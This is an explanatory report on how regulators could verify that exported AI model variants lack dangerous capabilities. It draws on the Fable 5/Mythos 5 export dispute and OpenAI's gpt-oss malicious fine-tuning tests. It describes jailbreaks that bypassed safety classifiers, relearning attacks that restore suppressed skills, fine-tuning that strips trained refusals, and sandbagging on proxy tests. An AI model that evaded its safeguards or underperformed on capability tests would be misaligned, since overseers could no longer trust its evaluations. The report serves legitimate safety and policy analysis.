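# How to verify that an AI model sold abroad lacks a dangerous capability

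## What it means for an exported model to lack a capability

An export variant is a version of an AI model that a developer offers to foreign buyers and says lacks some dangerous capability of the full model. The capability might be writing software exploits (programs that use a flaw in someone else's software to break into it) or giving working advice on biological weapons. The idea is appealing because most of what a foreign bank or hospital wants from a strong model involves neither. It became more pressing in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from two of its models. *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reported the order's reversal on 1 July.

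A regulator ruling on such a sale needs to know whether the variant lacks the capability or merely fails to show it. The natural check is to ask the variant for an exploit. If it produces one that works, the seller's claim is false. If it doesn't, the variant may be unable to write one, but it may also have refused, or the tester may have asked clumsily or left out tools that a real attacker would attach. The variant may also be sandbagging, which means scoring below its real ability on a test, whether through its own doing or its developer's. Repeated failures therefore put no upper bound on the variant's ability unless the tester can argue that an attacker would not have tried much harder or more skillfully.

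Looking inside the model does not offer an easy way around this. The Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) describes how developers build a model. They start with an architecture, a fixed arrangement of mathematical operations whose outputs are largely meaningless at first. They then train it on large quantities of data, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how heavily the result of each operation counts. The trained model's capabilities come from these weights, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that anyone who has them and enough computing power can run their own copy. There are billions of weights, and none is labelled as the source of a capability such as writing exploits, so a developer cannot remove that capability by deleting a marked section, and an inspector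 cannot confirm its absence by looking for a gap.

The weights can also change after the sale. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, and companies often use it to adapt a model to their own documents or house style. It can also bring back a capability that the developer removed, and fine-tuning done for that purpose is called a relearning attack.

Elicitation is any effort to make a model show its full ability. It ranges from better prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), to giving the model tools, allowing it repeated attempts and training it further. A test result means little unless the tester reports how much elicitation they did.

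The only conclusive test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would be to ask it for a recipe and grow the result, which testers will not do. They instead use proxy tests, which are harmless questions or tasks that stand in for the dangerous capability, such as questions about ordinary laboratory methods or hacking exercises on machines set aside for the purpose. A proxy test can overstate or understate the capability, since a model may know the textbook answers but be useless to someone whose experiment has failed, or may miss the textbook answers and still help. A developer who knows the questions can also train a variant to fail those questions specifically.

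### Three claims a seller can make

The statement "This version cannot write exploits" may mean any of three things, and a buyer or an official can easily take it as a stronger claim than the one the seller has tested.

- The refusal claim: when someone asks for the dangerous thing, the variant declines.
- The budget claim: no attack within a stated attack budget brings the capability out. The attack budget is the money, computing, data and skill that the test assumes an attacker has.
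- The removal claim: regaining the capability costs about as much as teaching it to a never-taught model, meaning a comparison model that someone has trained from scratch without the dangerous material. (Research papers call this comparison model an oracle.)

To see how they differ, suppose a developer with a model fluent in Danish has promised a buyer a version without any Danish.

Version A responds to every question asked in Danish with an apology in English. But when given half of a Danish letter, it completes the letter in good Danish. We can therefore claim that it refuses direct requests in Danish, but not that it is unable to write Danish.

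Version B produces no Danish under any prompt that anyone tries. A tester then fine-tunes it for an afternoon on two hundred Danish sentences, and it becomes fluent, using thousands of words that those sentences don't contain. The weights must already have held those words. Version B therefore passes if the attack budget covers only prompting, but fails if it includes an afternoon of training.

Only Version C satisfies the removal claim. After the same afternoon of training on the same sentences, it learns little beyond those sentences. To become fluent, it needs about as much Danish text as a model never trained on the language.

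The developer suppressed Danish in Version B. Suppression stops a model from showing a capability but leaves the means for it in the weights. Version C is a case of removal. Both versions may score zero on every existing Danish test on the day of the sale. They differ in how much effort it takes to restore the Danish, and a checker has to put in some of that effort to tell them apart.

Even when the removal claim is true, a buyer with a modest budget may be able to restore the capability. If Version C also knows Swedish and Norwegian, it will learn Danish quickly, as would a model that had never been taught Danish. The removal claim is still the strongest of the three as a statement about the weights, because it does not rest on a guess about the attacker's means, but a regulator also needs the budget claim to know what the teaching costs. This problem is probably worse for exploits than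 for biology. A model that is good at ordinary programming and debugging already has most of what exploit-writing takes, while weapons advice may depend more on particular facts that a developer can leave out.

Training a model as large as the full model, but never teaching it the capability, would cost about as much as training the full model did, and few sellers will pay that just for a comparison. Claims that a capability has been removed from the largest models will therefore tend to rely on comparisons between much smaller ones.

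### Three forms of sale

How much a seller has to show depends on what the buyer ends up holding.

With hosted access, the buyer uses the model through the seller's servers and never receives the weights. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that American frontier labs have traditionally sold their models this way, through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The buyer can write any prompt, attach tools, try thousands of jailbreaks and keep every answer. The seller can log the traffic, run a safety classifier (a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones), fix a vulnerability when someone finds it, and close the account.

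A buyer with only hosted access can still copy some of a model's capabilities through distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic has frequently warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models through masses of queries, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. But if the classifier reliably blocks exploits, the student gets few exploits to learn from, although it may still learn the underlying programming skill.

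Under hosted access with customer fine-tuning, the buyer uploads examples, and the seller trains a private copy of the model on them and hosts that copy for the buyer. This lets the buyer attempt a relearning attack, but the seller can screen the examples, cap the amount of training, and test each tuned copy before switching it on. Screening is difficult because the data that revive a suppressed skill need not look dangerous. For example, two hundred sentences from a Danish cookbook might have been enough to revive the suppressed skill in Version B.

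Once the weights are delivered, the buyer can fine-tune them on anything, delete any classifier that came in the package, edit the numbers directly, and start again from a clean copy whenever an attempt fails. Nobody else sees any of this. The buyer can also keep a variant that withstands every attack known in 2026 until someone publishes a better attack. An open-weight model is the extreme case, because anyone can download the weights and do the same. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish. A private sale adds a contract, which may deter a company but will hardly deter an intelligence service.

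For delivered weights, a refusal claim provides very little assurance, and a budget claim has to include fine-tuning. For plain hosted access, a refusal claim might be enough if the seller backs it with good monitoring and the budget for jailbreak attempts is generous.

The 2025 framework mentioned that US developers may need to store their models in facilities abroad to serve foreign customers well. If the seller keeps control of the machines, the weights have left the country but have not been delivered to those customers, who still have only hosted access.

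### The export law, briefly

US export law defines exports differently. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, whose first definition of an export, in *§ 734.13 Export*, is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. Sending weights to a server in Frankfurt fits this definition, whoever runs the server. Not every export needs a licence. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number, and it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June.

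A transfer within the country can also count as an export. If someone in the United States releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person there, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Foreign persons, for this purpose, include an engineer on a work visa but not lawful permanent residents. A California laboratory that lets such an engineer handle the weights has probably made an export, since the weights are, in Rozenshtein's view, the actual technology.

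It is disputed whether typing a prompt and reading the reply is also an export. The answer depends on what counts as a release, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines as inspection that reveals technology or source code, or spoken or written exchanges of it. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that a user of a hosted model sees no weights, architecture or source code, and that BIS itself wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The essay predicts Commerce will argue that access is equivalent to release because users can distill the model. It responds that people can also reverse-engineer object code, the machine-readable form of a program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The essay's reading of the current text seems the better one. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would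 extend export jurisdiction to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a single answer from a model could itself be an export. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for the development or use of controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If an answer containing such information is an export, a variant that never gives such answers would serve a legal purpose as well as a commercial one. Commerce did not take this approach in its June letter, which named the two models but not their outputs.

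The export regulations do not cover published weights. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution, except for some encryption software and certain files used in making firearms. A developer may therefore need a licence to sell weights to one foreign firm but not to post the same weights for anyone to download.

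For a time, under a framework issued in January 2025, the United States required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any destination. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the threshold as 10^26 training operations, with an exemption for closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. The threshold would therefore rise as open models improved, as The National Law Review observed.

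That rule had no category for a reduced version. It classified models by the computation used to train them, which does not fall when a developer later removes a capability. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces a note in the rule that expressly kept copies of models made abroad under control after fine-tuning or other later changes. A seller who used unlearning to make a variant of a controlled model would apparently still have needed the same licence.

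The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the announcement did not repeal it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS had to submit to Congress, and the law firm Pillsbury advised that the 2025 rule remained legally in effect. BIS formally ended the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mostly about chips. The new rule also removed 4E091, the classification number for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

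As of December 2026, no published US rule appears to define an acceptable reduced version of a restricted model. The closest thing is the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Outsiders can't tell whether a variant that scored below the threshold would escape the label, or whether the process includes any serious attempt to elicit capabilities before accepting a low score. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the models the framework covers among the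 things nobody outside could establish. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote in July that the Chinese government was apparently also considering export restrictions, which would cover open-weight models.

### Four kinds of change

There is no public standard to meet, so a seller chooses both the claim and the method. There are four kinds of method. Access limits leave the weights unchanged and restrict use through classifiers, customer checks or usage rules, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the two as one underlying model with different safeguards. Trained refusals come from fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests. Unlearning is further training intended to remove chosen knowledge or skills from a finished model. Training or distilling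 without the capability means building the variant from data, or from a teacher model's answers, that exclude the dangerous material from the start.

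## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model under two sets of access limits

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began selling one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, with safeguards meant to block its use for hacking and for dangerous biology. Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a few vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending widely used software. Both have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 is the closest real case to an export variant made by access limits alone, though Anthropic did not design it specifically for foreign buyers. Within three days the US government disputed that the limits worked.

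In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 known crashes in the Firefox browser and asked it to turn one into a working exploit, on a setup that lacked some of the browser's usual defences. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). Claude Opus 4.8, until then the company's most capable model on general sale, succeeded in 8.8%. Anthropic says that anyone who asks Fable 5 for this kind of work gets roughly what Opus 4.8 would give them.

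### The safeguards around the model

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ in the software that runs around the model on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic trained the model to decline some dangerous requests, but that training can't explain the difference because both products share the resulting weights.

That software screens requests in two stages. A small detector called a probe reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes, for all traffic. Suspicious exchanges go to a safety classifier, a separate language model, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the exchange is blocked. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of dangerous exchanges, then added attacks that its own automated testers had generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because those would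 let someone attack at scale.

In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user gets a notice. Customers who use the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback model.

The hard part is deciding what to block, because defenders and attackers do many of the same things. In a post on the safeguards published after the dispute, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four classes:

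| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

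The classifier deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as in the third row, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and set a wider one for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. On launch day, the company acknowledged that some harmless requests would be blocked at first. It also said that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

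Anthropic also keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, which lets its staff look for patterns of misuse and study any successful jailbreaks. These records can reveal a customer who has spent a week looking for ways around the safeguards, which a classifier could miss because it checks only the current exchange.

The safety margin also affects how much a jailbreak matters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier, but the request falls within the margin and was probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks only a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours with one technique.

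### What the tests before launch found

Two kinds of evidence supported Anthropic's claim at launch, and they support different conclusions. The first came from capability tests run with Fable 5's safeguards on. On ExploitBench, a set of exploit-writing tasks built from 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such work and published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. This is good evidence for a refusal claim, but the tasks ask for exploits openly, and nobody had disguised them to fool a classifier. The flag also came after 27 turns on average, in runs of up to 300, so a user would presumably have kept whatever the model had written by then.

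The second kind came from people trying to break the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (a British government testing body), private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours on this in total, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the British testers needed only a few hours with the launch version to find a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days they had extended it to malicious tasks with several steps, but they never got the model to complete a long attack. The institute called the results interim.

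That is close to the kind of budget claim a regulator could use, but it isn't very reassuring. A skilled government team got partway in two days, and a foreign intelligence service could spend months. It would have to work on Anthropic's servers, though, where Anthropic might notice and close the account.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence before any export or transfer of the two models to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*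 (2026), and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, described the step as unprecedented because it controlled access to a model as well as the model itself.

The letter cited a rule on exports for military-intelligence uses and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that provision before. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the military-intelligence rule a poor fit because it concerns users from a defined set of countries, while the order covered every foreign national, and because the letter did not say which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.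 It disputes that hosted access is a "release" of technology and argues that the model and its answers are informational material of a kind that US sanctions law protects.

Ten days before the letter, the White House had issued the executive order on frontier models described in the previous section. Under the order, agencies are to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Commerce acted under a separate statute, so the letter did not strictly contradict the clause, but a developer could easily miss the distinction. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House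 hearing in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path.

### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for all customers because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

Anthropic cannot tell from an American internet address whether a user is a foreign person, and even a passport check at login would leave gaps. Greenberg Traurig pointed out to its clients that a company may have built the model into a sales platform or an automated agent, and a foreign employee or contractor can then use the model without logging in to Anthropic. Anthropic sees a request from an American company's software and cannot tell who prompted it.

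Commerce's next letter avoided the problem by approving organisations. On 26 June, Lutnick waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for listed entities and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). A seller can check an organisation once and hold it responsible for its staff, so any workable customer check for an export variant would probably have to work this way.

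Commerce released Mythos 5 first, although it has fewer safeguards, and kept Fable 5 under control for four more days. It had more confidence in a list of known customers than in Fable 5's classifiers.

### The case for the order, and the case against it

The trigger was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

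Rozenshtein summarises the administration's side, as set out by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated a bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a senior official's complaint that the company's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Kessler later told the House that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, and said that such assessments are done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation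 (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI.

There are good reasons for this. By Anthropic's own account, the underlying model is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, and filters were the main thing preventing foreign users from using that skill. Amazon had commercial reasons to want the model on sale, which makes its warning more credible. If the filters had a serious hole, a few weeks of lost service would do far less harm than a few weeks of use by a hostile intelligence service. Officials could not know on 12 June how far the technique went, and they say they had first asked the company to stop.

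Anthropic replied that the bypass was trivial and the remedy disproportionate. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. According to the company, the flaws it had seen demonstrated were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it. Anthropic had also said at launch that people would find some jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release anything.

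Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic objected to a decision made without a published standard or a process, not to the government's power to block a model. By 14 June, more than 80 security specialists had signed an open letter against the restrictions. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had reviewed the findings and said that Amazon's team had asked what normal defenders would ask.

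### What Anthropic's comparison proves

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, and many of them found the same flaws. All eight models it tested could reproduce Fable 5's one exploit demonstration: five older Claude models (including the small Haiku 4.5), two OpenAI models, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi's result matters most for export control, because withholding Fable 5 from China doesn't keep people there from getting a skill that a Chinese model already has.

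The comparison with weaker models shows that the demonstration itself was harmless enough, but not what else the technique could have brought out. A checker would want the same technique tried on tasks that only the full model can do, such as the Firefox exploits, where success rates of 88.4% and 8.8% are easy to tell apart. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos 5 and reached only one borderline behaviour. If Anthropic reached that conclusion by running the bypass on hard targets, those results would be the most useful to publish, because the comparison with weaker models can't provide them.

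Anthropic also grades the incident a little generously, treating the bypass as a minor intrusion into the safety margin. Anthropic itself lists exploit development in the high-risk class, which the classifiers are supposed to block, and Fable 5 wrote exploit code. The refusal claim therefore failed in that instance, even if nobody gained a new offensive capability.

The company then trained a new classifier to detect the reported technique, and says it blocks over 99% of attempts. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9%, a stronger claim than Anthropic makes in its post.) The new classifier also caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

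A 99% block rate offers less protection than it seems to if an attacker can keep trying. If exactly one attempt in a hundred got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that what does get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and a customer who trips an alarm 99 times in a row ought to attract attention, so the protection depends heavily on monitoring. The 99% figure also covers only the technique the classifier was trained to catch and doesn't measure how well it would block a new one.

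CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the new ones, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". A foreign regulator could not do much with this opinion, because it comes in the seller's words and without any statement of how much effort the testers put into attacking the safeguards. It is also awkward for the Commerce Department, because if CAISI thought that well of the original safeguards, the department had shut down a model whose protections its own testers rated highly.

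### Which standard did Commerce apply?

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing his bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means that goods end up with someone other than the approved user. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

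The order appeared to require that no bypass exist at all. Nobody can meet that standard with current methods, and Commerce did not hold to it. It accepted a fix that works in "over 99%" of cases from a company that openly expects more jailbreaks. Anthropic prefers a standard under which a bypass must not give users more than other models already offer. Judging by the Amazon report, Fable 5 seems to have met that standard, and it would have met it on 12 June as well, so the standard can't explain why the government changed its mind.

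In between, Anthropic did close the reported bypass and make promises. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the 30 June letter rested on commitments to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. So the working standard appears to have been that the seller fixes known bypasses and keeps the government informed. That may be a sensible way to supervise a hosted service, but it is a judgement about the seller's conduct, and another company could not use it to work out how strong its own safeguards have to be.

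Of the two cleaner standards, no gain is the better one for an export variant, because it tests for the harm and a seller can pass it. Its drawback is that the baseline rises as other models improve, so the same variant may give out more and more and still pass. Sellers may like this, but regulators may not.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic has proposed a severity scale built largely on that idea, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four things:

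- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different attack tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors may raise the level if it seems too low for the danger, for instance because no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0.

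Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have scored as serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would presumably score zero too, but the company wrote the scale during a dispute about that finding. The scale still seems a real improvement on arguing over whether a jailbreak is "narrow". For export decisions, the last two scores need care. A technique that takes months of specialist work gets a low mark for discoverability, which is right if the worry is ordinary criminals. But foreign military intelligence, the user named in Lutnick's letter, can devote months of specialist work to finding one. A regulator worried about that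 user should look mostly at capability gain and breadth.

Anthropic also committed to giving government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with technical staff to help. It will tell these partners about significant jailbreaks, give them new safeguards for independent testing, and set aside computing power for government tests. Outside researchers can report suspected jailbreaks through a public programme. Access to the safeguards is the valuable part because, in this design, only the safeguards distinguish the restricted product from the full one.

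### What has changed since

The limits have changed several times. The successor model Fable 5.1 is designed to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5, but it lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's documentation. The company has also loosened the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the version released in November 2026, shows the same basic design. Flagged cybersecurity requests in most applications still go to Opus 4.8, although the company now has much stronger Opus models. This is probably because the newer models are dangerous themselves. With safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scores 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known flaws, ahead of Mythos 5.1 at 78.3%. Security teams and life scientists can apply for looser limits through verification programmes. Eligible customers can also use Fable 5.2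 with no retention, an exception to the 30-day rule, until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors records kept on the customer's own machines.

The government has still not published a standard for such safeguards, though Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases.

### What access limits can certify

When a product like Fable 5 is sold as a hosted service, a checker can certify something useful about it if the certificate describes the service. The certificate could state that on a given date, with given versions of the probe and classifier, testers with a given budget of time and skill failed to get a complete attack from the service. That would cover the refusal claim and a budget claim limited to prompting. The certificate could not support the removal claim, because Mythos 5 customers use the capability every day from the same weights.

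Such a certificate would go out of date quickly. The change in Fable 5.1 alone would have made a certificate for Fable 5 wrong about source code. The certificate would also have to name the fallback model, since a blocked user still gets that model's help, and say which customers have looser limits or no data retention. Its accuracy would also depend on the seller's computer security. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of reaching the model's unguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

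None of this carries over to delivered weights. Unless the weights were sealed in hardware that the buyer couldn't open, the buyer could choose not to run the probe and the classifier, and could remove the trained refusals with further training, as OpenAI did to its own open model to test it. The 407 flagged attempts and the 99% block rate would then describe software that the buyer wasn't running. A customer who received Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5, so the 88.4% figure would apply to them.

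## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing trained refusals by removing them

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. It could not put a classifier between the models and their users, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, so any safeguard had to be in the weights, and the main one was trained refusal. Before the release, OpenAI trained the refusals out of the larger model and measured what the model could then do.

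### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a model to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then trains it to behave as an assistant. The model learns to refuse requests in this second stage, often through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and the training shifts the weights towards the kinds of answer that scored well. If the grader rewards refusing requests for help with a weapon, the model learns to refuse them. OpenAI used a version called deliberative alignment, which teaches the model the company's written safety rules and how to reason about them before answering.

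The refusal training worked by the usual measures. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), known jailbreaks got unsafe answers from the larger model no more than about 2% of the time in any category tested.

But the grader scores only the answers. A model that can explain how to make a weapon but refuses scores as well as one that can't, so the training suppresses the knowledge without any incentive to erase it. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the refusals, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The safety group Concordia AI wrote these guidelines with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

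### The attacker OpenAI imagined

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the test, called malicious fine-tuning. It assumes an attacker who knows machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

That last assumption is more about skill than money. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time to train gpt-oss-120b. At two dollars an hour, a plausible rental price for 2025, that would cost about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum, though this leaves out staff, data and failed experiments.

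The team worked on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b. They first trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and scores on general science questions held up. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, using the same software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

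### What came out in biology

For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned. The training data combined public and internal biology question sets with laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. The team added the protocols because, in early experiments, the model fell furthest short of human experts at finding such errors.

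They then gave it four proxy tests. Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of things people usually learn only by working in the field. Gryphon Free Response requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA questions describe a failed experiment based on a published protocol, and the model has to work out how to fix it. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses 52 protocols that scientists wrote from their own lab work and that are not available online.

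| Test (scores in %) | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Fully strengthened | Best other open model | o3 | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

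The Gryphon row clearly shows suppression. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training that rewarded compliance, but before the extra biology training, it scored 62.5%, about three times the rough expert baseline. A checker who had only asked the released model questions would have reported that it knew nothing useful. Removing the refusals made little difference on the other three tests, whose questions are harmless enough that the released model rarely refused to answer them.

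The rest of the training helped less, adding nine points on Gryphon and Tacit Knowledge but only two on TroubleshootingBench. Even with the protocol data, the model scored well below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the strengthened gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

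OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the original training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The cut made no visible difference to the biology test results. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without such a cut, does about as well as gpt-oss on general tests, and once the team had removed its refusals, it did about as well on the biology tests too.

### What came out in cybersecurity

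For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles where the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a web browser and a command line with standard break-in tools. To stop it from looking up the answers, the team blocked every site known to carry solutions and pages that contained a challenge's hidden text.

OpenAI kept professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five simulated networks where the model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. A challenge counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. The strengthened model scored three percentage points below o3 on the professional challenges, and its gain over the released version was within the margin of error. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints.

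The released model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser hardly helped either. The model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in 4%. Most failures came from problems that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, misreading tool output, or abandoning promising approaches too early.

The team also tried training on another model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points. To estimate what sheer persistence would achieve, they fitted this curve to the results:

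pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

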